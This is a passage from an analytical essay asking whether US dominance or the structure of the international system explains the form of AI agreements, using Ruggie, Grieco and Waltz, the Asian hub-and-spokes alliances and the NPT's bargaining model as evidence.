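# Whether a dominant state or the structure of the international system explains the form of AI agreements

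## The two explanations and what each predicts

Governments have dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the computing power behind them, in several ways. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips under its own law. It has also made deals with individual governments and formed small groups of partners to work on supply chains. Dozens of states have signed summit declarations, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has produced a binding treaty. Scholars of international relations have two existing explanations for why agreements take the form they do. One starts from the needs of the strongest state, and the other from the distribution of power among all states in a world with no government above them.

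Both explanations come from twentieth-century arguments about trade, money and military alliances. They often predict the same outcome, so it is easy to claim a success for either. Telling them apart requires fairly exact definitions and some tests fixed in advance.

### Four forms of agreement

The form of an agreement depends on who takes part and whether the same rules bind them all. Strictness is a separate question, because a deal between two states can be more binding than a declaration by sixty, which may impose no obligations.

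A unilateral measure is a rule that one state adopts alone and that changes what other states can do. A bilateral deal joins two states on terms fitted to that pair. A club is an arrangement among a few states that its founders chose. A multilateral agreement is harder to define. The usual definition around 1990 only required that three or more governments coordinate their policies. In his 1992 article *Multilateralism*, Ruggie objected that this included arrangements nobody would want to call multilateral.

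Ruggie's main example was the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany from 1934. Germany negotiated separately with each partner over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what price. It often bought more than it sold, then required the partner to use up the credit by reinvesting in Germany or buying overpriced German goods, which made the partner doubly dependent on Germany. Ruggie pointed out that these deals could have covered the whole world without becoming multilateral, because their terms applied only case by case and product by product.

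The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade accord, is a contrasting case. Its members also negotiated many of their tariff cuts in pairs, but the most-favoured-nation rule extended each cut to every other member. Ruggie calls an arrangement multilateral when it rests on "generalized" principles of conduct, which are rules for how to act in a whole class of cases, whatever the interests of the particular parties. The same distinction applies to security. In an alliance, A promises to help B if C attacks. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks, so A cannot take a side in advance.

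Each member of a multilateral arrangement expects what Ruggie, borrowing from Robert Keohane, called diffuse reciprocity, a rough balance of benefits overall and in the long run. Partners in a bilateral deal expect specific reciprocity, an even exchange at every moment. Ruggie thought the multilateral form should be rare because it is demanding for states, so a period when it is common needs explaining.

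Clubs and multilateral agreements can overlap. NATO's founders chose its members and then bound them by a general rule that an attack on any of them calls for a response from all. An agreement with both selected members and a general rule counts as multilateral, so NATO is classed as multilateral with restricted entry.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) applies Ruggie's definition to AI. The general principles that Natorski found in documents of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies are shared descriptions of AI as opening a new era, spreading inevitably, and bringing both opportunity and danger. These probably do not meet Ruggie's standard, because none of them specifies what a state should do in any class of cases. A declaration in such language can have a hundred signatures and still be only weakly multilateral. By the same standard,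 American deals with twenty governments, each on its own terms, are bilateral.

### The hegemonic explanation

A hegemon is a state with enough advantage in some area to set terms for others. The theory about hegemons began with the observation that trade and currency exchange were unusually open in the late nineteenth century, when Britain dominated the world economy, and again in the middle of the twentieth, when the United States did. No state dominated between the wars, and the economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that this helps explain why the Great Depression was so deep.

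Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, meaning that no state can be kept from enjoying it and one state's enjoyment does not use it up. Such goods tend to go unsupplied because each state would rather let another pay. Suppose stability costs 10 to provide and is worth 20 to the world. If five states share the benefit equally, each gets 4, and none will pay 10 alone. But a state that takes 60 per cent of the benefit gets 12, so it will pay the full 10 even if the others contribute nothing.

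In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from states' interests. He started with four goals: national income, social stability, political power and economic growth. The effect of open trade on these goals depends on a state's size and level of development, and a large, advanced state has the most to gain. Krasner therefore concluded that trade is most likely to be open when a single state dominates in potential economic power. He conceded that his data largely but not completely supported this. On a stricter count, three of his six historical periods fit.

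In Robert Gilpin's harsher version, as summarised in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), dominant powers build international institutions and write their own interests into them. Gilpin's hegemon imposes an order on other states rather than paying for one they enjoy, as Kindleberger's does. In both versions, the dominant state acts because it gains the most.

None of this yet says much about form, which is where Stone and colleagues come in. In their model the hegemon moves first: it sets a level of effort and picks a coalition to supply it, and the other states then decide whether to go along. It can let everyone enjoy the results, free riders included, or pay to shut non-contributors out. If it shuts them out, its payoff is

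(W + h)·aᵇ − aᶜ − m

where h is the hegemon's own size, W the combined size of the others, a the effort it asks of each, and m the cost of exclusion. The first term is what the joint effort produces, with b below 1 so that extra effort yields less and less. The second is what the effort costs the hegemon.

Stone and colleagues simulated 2,000 randomly drawn worlds for each of 25 types and increased the hegemon's size from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. In worlds made up of many small states, the effort it demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while its coalition shrank from 44 to 32 per cent of what the other states could jointly muster. In the model, for any cost of exclusion, there is a size above which the hegemon prefers to discriminate. A very large state wants deep cooperation, so it loses more to free riders. Its threat to punish them by stopping work also becomes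 hard to believe, because it does most of the work for its own benefit.

That is close to the reverse of the classic theory, which linked hegemony with openness. Some of the history is consistent with it. British power peaked during a turn towards bilateral trade deals, and the United States, already the leading industrial power, pursued bilateral trade in the 1930s. The burst of multilateral institutions after 1945 is harder for Stone and colleagues to explain. They attribute it to the Soviet threat, which they say made discriminating against allies too dangerous. This is plausible, but the model includes the Soviet Union only as a high value of m. Because one can raise m after seeing the result, the model does not rule out much.

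If the United States is dominant, one version of the theory predicts open, general rules and another predicts exclusive deals. To predict the form of an agreement, we have to specify what the dominant state needs. It has two kinds of containment needs, with different consequences.

One aim a dominant state may have is to hold back a rival by denying it something. The form of the agreement should then depend on who controls the supply. If the United States controls all of it, a unilateral measure is enough. If a few other states control part of it, the United States needs their cooperation and should form a club of suppliers with them. An agreement with general rules, open to any state, would be useless because the rival could join.

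The other need is to restrain partners from reselling to the rival, building an independent capability, or dragging the United States into their own quarrels. A bilateral deal suits this best because its terms can address what a particular partner might do, and the partner bargains alone. Miles Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* records that the United States after 1945 opposed bilateral and discriminatory arrangements because it believed they gave the powerful more leverage over the weak. A dominant state that wanted such leverage would have the same reason to choose them.

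The needs can also conflict. A supplier club makes it easier for partners to combine against Washington, while separate deals leave gaps through which goods can reach the rival.

### The structural explanation

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), began from anarchy, meaning only that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Each state must therefore see to its own survival. International systems then differ in how capabilities are distributed among states, and above all in polarity, the number of great powers. When there are two, each watches the other closely because no other state can do it much harm. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that each great power tries to get as much power as it can because it cannot be sure of the others' intentions. In both theories, it matters little who governs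 a state.

Waltz was explaining war and the balance of power, and he denied that his theory could account for particular foreign policies. Using it to predict the form of agreements therefore extends it. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) connects the theory to cooperation by arguing that, under anarchy, a partner may later become an enemy, so a state has to consider how much the partner gains as well as how much it gains itself. A state may stay out of an arrangement that would benefit it greatly if the partner would benefit more.

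Grieco put this into a formula. If V is a state's own gain, W its partner's, and k its sensitivity to the gap between them, the deal is worth

U = V − k(W − V)

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal that gives one state 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. The first state values the deal at its own gain minus k times the gap. If k is 0.7, the value is 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, and the state barely accepts. If k is 0.8, the value is 25 − 28 = −3, and the state refuses, even though the deal would have left both states better off than before.

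The first state would sign if its partner handed over 2 units of its gain, making the split 27 and 58. The gap would fall to 31, and the deal would be worth 27 − 24.8 = 2.2 to the first state. In general, a state accepts once its share of the joint gain reaches k/(1 + 2k), which is 31 per cent when k is 0.8, 45 per cent when k is 5, and close to half when k is very large. Rivals can therefore cooperate through an agreement based on specific reciprocity, in which they fit the division to the two of them and keep checking it, whereas a general rule that treats all members alike does not control how the gains are divided. If neither side can tell what a concession is worth, as may well be true of an AI capability that nobody has yet built, there is no split that both will trust.

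Lieshout thought Grieco was too pessimistic about cooperation, even on realist assumptions, because Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally who gains far more from the alliance than it does, and a state content with the status quo may refuse a deal that favours it. Lieshout also argued that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains. If that is right, k, which measures this sensitivity, should be high between the United States and China and low between the United States and a small Gulf monarchy. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* traces the concern with relative gains to the constraints that states face rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead.

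Adding more states can make the same deal acceptable. Suppose two other states stand outside the deal of 25 and 60 and gain nothing, with k still at 0.8. If the first state cares equally about its position against all three others, it falls 35 behind one of them and pulls 25 ahead of each of the other two. The average gap is now 5 in its favour, so the deal is worth 25 + 4 = 29 to it, and it signs without a side payment. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued formally that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but matter much less once there are more than two competitors. He allowed that they may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states are central.

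That qualification may matter, because in the arithmetic the extra states help only if the first state cares about its standing against them. If it worries about a single rival, the others drop out of the sum and the deal's value returns to −3. A fifty-member treaty that includes the United States and China might therefore be no easier to agree than a treaty between those two alone.

Realists objected. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher replied that states care about percentage gains, not absolute ones, and that the number of states usually rises because one of them breaks up. On those assumptions, relative gains can keep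 inhibiting cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. The first point matters for AI, as the figures below show, but the second has little to do with it.

In rough terms, the structural explanation predicts that two great powers will agree on little, and that their agreements will be narrow and balanced item by item. It also predicts that a great power will deal more easily with much weaker states, because their gains do not threaten it. Agreements open to all states will either require very little or lack one of the great powers. A US election should not change these patterns.

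### How dominant the United States is in AI

The hegemonic explanation holds only if the United States has a large enough lead to set terms, and the structural explanation, at least in its two-power version, holds only if China counts as a great power in AI.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", though his figures show an uneven balance. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, the combined computing power of the linked processors that train and run AI models, while China had 15 per cent. The American lead in notable models was narrower, with forty from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The balance in talent is more ambiguous, because the United States attracts the most talented researchers but China trains close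 to half of the world's top tier.

The computing figure was seventeen months old by October 2026, and companies have built data centres rapidly since, so it gives only an order of magnitude. It also measures an input. The lag in months between the best Chinese and the best American models would measure output, and it can shrink while the hardware gap stays the same if Chinese laboratories learn to train well on fewer chips. An export rule could therefore preserve the hardware gap without preserving the American lead in models.

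Mosher's point about percentages applies here. If the world's cluster performance is set at 100 units, the United States has 75 and China has 15. An agreement that let each add 5 would leave the gap at 60 units but reduce the American lead from 5:1 to 4:1. Whether Washington had conceded anything would depend on whether its officials measure the lead as a difference or a ratio.

The American lead also depends on foreign companies and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of those chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and much industrial equipment, and can restrict their sale. The United States can set terms for many states, but it cannot shut China out of the newest hardware without Dutch and Taiwanese help. The case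 for calling this hegemony is good in cluster performance but much weaker in chipmaking equipment.

Segal adds that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union hope to make the AI world multipolar by building an advantage in some part of the supply chain. He is not sure they can, because if advanced models speed up the development of their successors, the gap between the leaders and the rest could become too wide to close.

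### Needs, position and domestic politics

The main difficulty in comparing the two explanations is that they may be the same. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, describe the theory's basic contention as the claim that the distribution of power among states is the primary determinant of how the international economy works. That is a claim about structure, and Waltz could have accepted it. A dominant state's desire to hold back a rival also depends on structure, because it arises from having a rival. If a dominant state's needs follow entirely from its position in the system, then explaining an agreement by those needs adds nothing to a structural explanation.

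It is also circular to infer from a bilateral deal that Washington wanted to restrain its partner, and then to explain the deal by that wish. *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (Ramich, Potemkina and Demina, 2026) says that the technology alliances of the United States aim to contain China's potential and preserve American dominance. That may be right, but the paper's evidence from American documents is a count of words such as "leadership", "privacy" and "innovation". Such a count cannot show why an alliance has two members or ten, or what the officials who founded it wanted.

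Evidence of the dominant state's needs must come from outside the agreement, such as what officials wrote before the negotiation began, which drafts they rejected, and what they were demanding from the same partner on other matters. The need must also be specific enough to have implied a different form of agreement with a different partner. "Stopping this government from re-exporting chips" is specific enough, but "preserving American leadership" is not, because it fits any form.

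A third possible explanation is domestic politics. Ruggie thought that a permissive domestic environment in the leading powers mattered at least as much as hegemony for the spread of multilateral arrangements, and sometimes more. In his view, it mattered more after 1945 that the hegemon was American than that there was a hegemon. He also cites a case in which a legislature settled the form of an agreement. The League of Nations failed in the United States Senate over the difference between collective security and an alliance. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition, objected to a permanent and universal commitment and favoured stronger, more specific guarantees to France, though the distribution of power was the same under either plan.

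In AI, domestic politics includes companies. According to Segal, private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies investing on that scale have their own views on whom they should be allowed to sell to, so an agreement that looks strategic may partly reflect their commercial interests.

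### Four tests

Four questions, put to each arrangement in turn, help to separate the candidates.

| Test | Hegemonic explanation | Structural explanation | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sought this form, and who refused another? | Washington sought it to meet a need it already had, and refused forms that partners preferred | Each great power refuses whatever would help the other more, and China does so as readily as the United States | The refusal that counted came from Congress, a party or an industry |
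| Does form vary with what Washington needs from each partner while the distribution of power stays the same? | Yes: equally strong partners get different forms | No: equally strong partners get similar forms | Form varies, but with lobbies and elections |
| What form appears where the United States is absent or opposed? | Little that lasts, unless another strong state supplies it for needs of its own | Much the same forms as elsewhere, with rivalry visible in who stays out | It depends on politics in other capitals |
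| Does the form survive a new administration? | Yes, while the need lasts | Yes, while the distribution of power lasts | Often not, if the new president campaigned against it |

The comparison across partners is the most useful because it holds the structure of the international system constant while Washington's needs vary. The partners must be similar in strength. A difference between the deals offered to Japan and to a country with no chip industry would not show which explanation is right, since the two countries differ in capability as well as in what Washington wants from them.

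Arrangements without the United States help test whether American needs explain the form of AI agreements. If European, Chinese and UN initiatives take the same forms as American ones, American needs cannot be the whole reason. This inference is weaker when the United States still influenced the result, for instance because negotiators weakened a text in the hope that the United States would join.

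A change of administration can help show whether domestic politics explains an agreement's form, but it does little to distinguish between the other two explanations. Shares of computing power hardly change between an election and an inauguration, so a form that collapses in those months probably depended on the people who left office. Survival is harder to interpret because the need for the agreement may have lasted, the distribution of power may have stayed the same, or the arrangement may have become convenient, in line with Keohane's argument that institutions can outlast the hegemony that produced them. A new government may also keep an arrangement in name but stop carrying it out, so an arrangement has survived only if its members, obligations and activity all continue.

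Evidence of which governments refused which proposals is the best kind, but also the scarcest, because governments publish what they signed and seldom what they turned down. A joint statement with one partner may mean that Washington wanted a bilateral deal, or that it proposed a club of several states and only one agreed to join.

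## Why American alliances were bilateral in Asia and multilateral in Europe

In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO. The United States then signed separate security treaties with its main allies in East Asia: Japan in September 1951, South Korea in October 1953, and the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan in December 1954. Each ally had a strong military tie to the United States and almost none to the other two. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called these allies "spokes on a wheel", and scholars still call the arrangement a hub-and-spokes system.

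The United States was dominant in both regions, in the same years and against the same rival, so the number of great powers cannot by itself explain the difference. Local conditions might explain it, and the political scientist Victor Cha listed several in the Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), a public talk about his research. Europe had a continuous land front, while Asia was partly continental and partly maritime. China complicated the contest between the two superpowers, and Asian countries traded little with each other. Cha had taught this list to students for years before he decided that it left out a choice made by American officials.

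### Cha's powerplay argument

In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) argues that Washington chose bilateral alliances in Asia because it feared what its own allies might do. He defines a powerplay as an alliance between unequal states that gives the larger one as much control as possible over the smaller one's actions.

The argument starts with Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan. Both were reliable anti-communists, but each governed part of a divided country and wanted the rest. An attack by either could have pulled the United States into a war with China. A great power would normally keep its distance from such an ally. But after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American officials came to believe the domino theory, that if one small country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. They thought they would have to rescue Rhee or Chiang even from a war he had started.

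Washington promised to defend Syngman Rhee's South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan, and made both leaders dependent on American aid, which it could reduce whenever they became reckless. In a bilateral alliance it could reduce aid on its own, but in a regional organisation it would have had to persuade the other members, and the small allies could have voted together against it.

Cha's strongest archival evidence concerns Taiwan. Chiang paid guerrillas in Burma to raid China and stationed troops on islands close to the Chinese coast. Eisenhower told officials he feared that Chiang wanted to draw the United States into a nuclear war with the mainland, and he held back a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas. The alliance terms were also meant to restrain Chiang. Taiwan had to promise not to launch large operations against the mainland without consulting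 Washington, and the treaty left it unclear whether the United States would defend the offshore islands.

Rhee talked openly of invading North Korea. On 18 June 1953, when negotiators were close to an armistice in the Korean War, he released 27,000 North Korean prisoners whom the communist side wanted returned. American officials feared that he would take his troops out of the United Nations command and attack alone. They considered arranging a coup against him, then offered him a treaty. The treaty obliged the United States to defend South Korea only if it was attacked, and Rhee had to leave operational control of his forces with the Americans. The Asan Forum's *The Case of South Korea* quotes Eisenhower's private view that Rhee was "such an unsatisfactory ally" that it was hard not to condemn him in the strongest terms.

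Japan fits less well, because it had no civil war to resume and no leader who wanted to retake lost territory. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought Japan was the only great power in Asia, and Cha argues that Washington needed control over it for a different reason, to make it a dependable ally. According to Gallicchio, American military planners had similarly concluded that if the United States controlled Japan, neither civil war in China nor Soviet expansion into Manchuria would endanger American security.

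This explains why Washington wanted control over Japan, but not why control required a bilateral treaty. By Cha's own account, Dulles, then a State Department consultant, considered putting Japan into a group of Pacific states. But when he sounded out governments in the region in 1951, Australia and New Zealand refused because they still feared Japan, and the Japanese also preferred a treaty with the United States alone.

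### What the allies wanted

Cha argues that Washington used bilateral alliances to restrain its partners and that it chose the bilateral form for that purpose. Izumikawa's 2020 article, based on American, Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean records, mainly disputes the second claim.

He relies on the policy papers of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. NSC 125/2, a Truman administration paper from August 1952, recommended that the United States encourage collective security arrangements in the Pacific, and join them where desirable, with Japan as an important member. NSC 5429/5, which the Eisenhower administration adopted in December 1954, set the goal of a Western Pacific pact that would include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. By then all three bilateral treaties existed. Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending, and allies who defended each other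 would need fewer American troops. According to its preamble, the South Korean treaty would serve until a broader regional system developed.

Izumikawa distinguishes a defensive regional alliance from an offensive one, which would have supported attempts to retake communist territory. He then ranks each government's preferences.

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
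| United States | Defensive regional alliance | Hub and spokes | Offensive regional alliance |
| Japan | Hub and spokes | Defensive regional alliance | Offensive regional alliance |
| South Korea | Offensive regional alliance | Hub and spokes | Defensive regional alliance |
| Taiwan | Offensive regional alliance | Defensive regional alliance | Hub and spokes |

Only Japan's first choice was a hub-and-spokes system, in which each ally had a separate alliance with the United States. But a regional alliance needed the consent of every member. Japan and South Korea preferred hub and spokes to a defensive regional alliance, and Japan and the United States preferred it to an offensive one. Hub and spokes was also the only arrangement the United States could build without getting its three allies to agree with each other.

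Japan asked for a bilateral arrangement early. In May 1950 Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida sent word that his government was ready to sign a security treaty and would ask the Americans to keep their bases in Japan if Washington found it awkward to ask. In February 1951 his negotiators produced a draft. When an American asked whether Japan would contribute to a regional pact, they dismissed the idea. In 1955 Japan offered to help defend places such as Guam, but under questioning its officials said the offer did not cover the areas around Korea or Taiwan.

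Rhee would not join a pact with Japan, which had ruled Korea as a colony. Resentment may not have been his only reason, because Chiang had fought a long war against Japan and still wanted it in the pact. Izumikawa argues that the more security an ally received from the United States, the less it had to gain from the other allies. American forces already protected Japan, so a promise to fight for Seoul would have brought Japan more risk than safety. South Korean officials feared that a larger role for Japan would let the Americans leave, and Eisenhower did hope to shift some of the burden to Japan. Taiwan was the least sure of American protection and the most eager for a regional alliance. It renewed its proposals in 1961, when Kennedy's officials hinted at better relations with Beijing.

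On this account, American guarantees helped defeat the American plan for a regional alliance. Washington had been reluctant to give those guarantees. Eisenhower rejected Rhee's request for a treaty in May 1953 and changed his mind only after the prisoner release. Dulles put off Chiang's requests until China began shelling the offshore islands in September 1954. In both cases the pressure for an alliance came from outside Washington, which then used the treaty's terms to restrain its new ally.

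Cha replies that the Pacific pact proposal of 1950–51 was "window dressing" and that Washington was cool towards regional schemes from Rhee, Chiang and President Quirino of the Philippines. Izumikawa can answer that the United States could consistently refuse a pact that might start a war while wanting one that would save money. In *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*, Hemmer and Katzenstein offer a better reply, observing that the United States never pressed its Asian allies to accept Japan as hard as it pressed its European allies to accept Germany. A regional pact may therefore have been a goal in American policy papers for years without Washington being willing to give up much for it.

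Washington probably wanted a regional alliance, but not enough to risk its existing alliances. Eisenhower asked Rhee in person to normalise relations with Japan and was angry when he refused. The United States also stayed out of the Asian People's Anti-Communist League, which South Korea and Taiwan helped to found in 1954, because Rhee would not admit Japan.

Washington may also have wanted a much looser pact than NATO. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), founded in 1954, had eight members, including Britain, France, Thailand and the Philippines. Its treaty described an attack on a member only as a threat to peace and safety, and it had no unified command. Hemmer and Katzenstein found that State Department officials tried to avoid the acronym because it invited comparison with NATO, and that a Defense Department official objected that a "NATO pattern" would reduce American freedom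 of action. By Ruggie's standard, such a pact has a multilateral membership but much weaker rules than NATO. Izumikawa's documents and Cha's argument are easier to reconcile if Washington wanted its allies to help each other without gaining any say over American forces.

### Why the United States bound itself in Europe

If separate alliances give a dominant state more leverage, we need to explain why the United States gave up that leverage in Europe. Steven Weber, whose work on NATO Hemmer and Katzenstein discuss, argues that American policymakers thought a world with several great powers would be more stable than one with two, and that a multilateral NATO would help Western Europe become an independent centre of power. Hemmer and Katzenstein object that the United States also rebuilt Japan, but through a bilateral alliance. A defender of Weber could reply that Europe's strength was divided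 among several states, which had to combine to become a great power, whereas Japan was already a single state.

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a more general reason, which he calls strategic restraint. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it is likely to have later. It can coerce weaker states, which uses up resources and gives them reason to resist, or it can accept institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker states fear that the leader will either dominate or abandon them. An institution with shared rules gives them a say in decisions and makes it harder for the leader to leave. In return, they accept an order that may still benefit the leader after its advantage has shrunk.

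By this logic, a dominant state should bind itself most where its partners have something valuable to withhold. Western Europe had industry, armies that would recover, and the option of neutrality. Rhee in South Korea and Chiang in Taiwan had little to offer in 1950 and no other protector. Japan again fits poorly, because it had industrial potential and American officials worried that it might become neutral. But Japan's leaders used their bargaining power to get a bilateral treaty, so there was little demand for a multilateral one.

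Hemmer and Katzenstein think power and interest cannot fully explain the difference without collective identity. American officials saw Europeans as roughly equal members of their own community and Asians as alien and inferior. They therefore did not trust Asian governments with the influence that a multilateral alliance would give them. Supporters of NATO spoke constantly of a common civilisation. Will Clayton, a former assistant secretary of state, told the Senate that he hoped for an Atlantic union that would begin with countries that shared American ideals of freedom and were white.

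They also cite psychological research finding that people care more about absolute gains when sharing with their own group and more about relative gains when dealing with outsiders. In Grieco's formula, k would therefore be lower between the United States and Europe than between the United States and Asia. This difference probably mattered little, because South Korea was too weak for its gains to worry Washington. Their point about trust is more convincing.

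Hemmer and Katzenstein admit that their evidence on identity is sketchy. Britain and France belonged to SEATO, but American officials, partly because they disliked European colonialism in Asia, did not want to work with the two countries there as they did in NATO. Italy and Portugal entered NATO for strategic reasons, though Italy has no Atlantic coast and Portugal was a dictatorship. Izumikawa adds that a weak sense of community did not stop the United States from seeking an Asian pact. Hatch (2022), in *European integration, Asian subordination*, attributes the difference between the Asian and European alliances to both cultural identity and political power.

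Other scholars attribute the difference to the allies. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, argues that Asian states had developed a norm against collective defence. Izumikawa replies that South Korea and Japan accepted foreign command and foreign bases, which intrude on sovereignty more than collective defence does. According to *‘We need allies and collective security’*, smaller allies that commit to collective security show their protector that they are determined to defend the status quo. That may help explain why the alliance in Europe was multilateral, but South Korea's Rhee and Taiwan's Chiang wanted to overturn the status quo.

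In 1947 the United States signed a multilateral defence treaty with Latin American governments, which were also far weaker than it was and which its officials seldom regarded as equals. Weakness and cultural distance therefore do not rule out a multilateral alliance. The treaty is easier to reconcile with Cha's argument, since few of those governments seemed likely to drag the United States into a war with a communist power.

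### Needs, structure and domestic politics in the alliances

Washington refused an offensive alliance because of the need that Cha identifies, but Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand did much to block regional alliances that Washington was willing to consider. The hegemonic explanation does not explain their resistance well, because it implies that weaker states will accept the form they are offered.

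The terms of the treaties reflect American needs more clearly than their bilateral form does. Washington wanted to restrain Rhee and Chiang and to keep Japan's territory and industry on its side, and all three got bilateral treaties, but on different terms. Rhee had to leave his army under American control, Chiang had to consult before attacking, and Japan had to provide bases and let American forces put down domestic disturbances. A dominant state can therefore use a bilateral alliance to restrain a partner, but it is less certain that the wish to restrain partners led to the bilateral form.

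The structural explanation fits the contrast between Europe and Asia only if it considers the strength of the allies as well as the great powers, because American officials expected Europe to recover and most of Asia to stay weak. We cannot tell from this case whether the need to restrain allies or the allies' capability mattered more, since the allies who most needed restraining were also among the weakest.

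Asian efforts to form alliances without the United States produced little that lasted. In 1953 Rhee declined Chiang's proposed defence treaty, saying it would have no practical effect. The anti-communist league remained ineffective, and a South Korean plan for an Organization of East Asian Nations ended when Rhee's government fell in 1960.

Domestic politics had more effect on which region got American attention than on the form of American alliances. Many Republicans wanted to put Asia first, but Hemmer and Katzenstein found that even these Republicans did not want a multilateral alliance there. The bilateral pattern continued under Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy. The United States ended its alliance with Taiwan only after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, by which time the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union.

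Izumikawa's mechanism also depends on what the allies received from the United States, which was a security guarantee. A country with a firm guarantee may have little need for a neighbour's promise to fight, but a country that buys American technology may still want other suppliers. A hub-and-spokes pattern in another field, such as recent American AI deals with individual governments, could therefore have a different cause.

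## The nuclear non-proliferation regime: one treaty, many side deals

American alliances in the early Cold War were bilateral in one region and multilateral in another. The agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons combine the two forms. The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has almost every state as a member. The United States and the Soviet Union also made separate arrangements with particular governments, using security guarantees, aid and threats. A few states stayed out of the treaty.

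*The Nuclear Club* sets out the terms of the non-proliferation treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that qualified by 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joins gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it has a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. By Ruggie's standard the treaty is multilateral, because its rules do not depend on who a member's friends or enemies are, though the five have different obligations from the other members.

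Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why the regime combines one treaty with many side deals. In his account, a group of founders offers other states benefits in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Offering every state the same terms takes only one negotiation, but gives most of them more than was needed to win their agreement. Separate terms avoid that excess but require a negotiation with each state.

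### The price of joining

Verdier models the non-nuclear states as pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. The rivalry has intensity z, and building weapons costs c. If one rival arms alone, it gains z in influence and pays c, while the other loses z. If both arm, the influence cancels out and each gets −c. If neither arms, both get 0. Arming improves a state's position by z − c whatever its rival does, so when z is larger than c, both arm and end up worse off than if neither had.

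The founders offer each state a payment a for giving up weapons, and threaten a penalty d for refusing to join and a penalty s for joining and then cheating. In the NPT, the payment is access to civilian nuclear technology. States that stay out lose access to fuel and equipment, and cheats face referral to the UN Security Council. Joining costs a state z − c, earns it a, and spares it d, so it joins if

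a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose c is 2 and d is 1, and leave cheating aside for now. Three states with z of 3, 6 and 10 then need payments of 0, 3 and 7. A uniform offer that brings in all three has to be 7, for a total of 21. Tailored offers cost only 10, but the founders have to negotiate three agreements. They can also write a treaty that pays each state 3, which is enough for the first two, and add a side deal worth another 4 for the third. That costs 13 in payments and takes two negotiations. The cheapest arrangement depends on T, the cost of negotiating each agreement.

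| Arrangement | Payments | Negotiations | Total if T = 2 | Total if T = 5 | Total if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty paying 7 to all | 21 | 1 | 23 | 26 | **30** |
| Treaty paying 3, plus one side deal | 13 | 2 | 17 | **23** | 31 |
| Three separate deals | 10 | 3 | **16** | 25 | 37 |

The founders do best by combining a treaty with separate deals when T is between 3 and 8. They do best with separate deals alone when T is below 3, and with a treaty alone when T is above 8.

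The founders can also choose to leave a state out. Suppose T is 5 and they value each state's restraint at 10. Bringing in the state with z of 10 would cost them 12, with 7 in payment and 5 in negotiation, which is more than its restraint is worth. They still have to punish it, because the threat of d reduces the payments the other states demand. Without that threat, the other three would demand 1, 4 and 8. If punishing the state costs the founders 1, they lose 1 by leaving it out and 2 by bringing it in.

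Verdier proves the same pattern for any number of rival pairs, provided that negotiating costs are neither very low nor very high. States with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms alone. The founders add a side deal for states with intermediate compliance costs, because raising the treaty's payment would raise it for every member. They exclude and punish the states with the highest compliance costs. When negotiating costs rise, the founders rely on the treaty alone for more states and also exclude more states.

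Cheating adds a further condition. A state that joins and secretly arms keeps the payment if nobody notices, which happens with probability q. It stays honest only if

a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s

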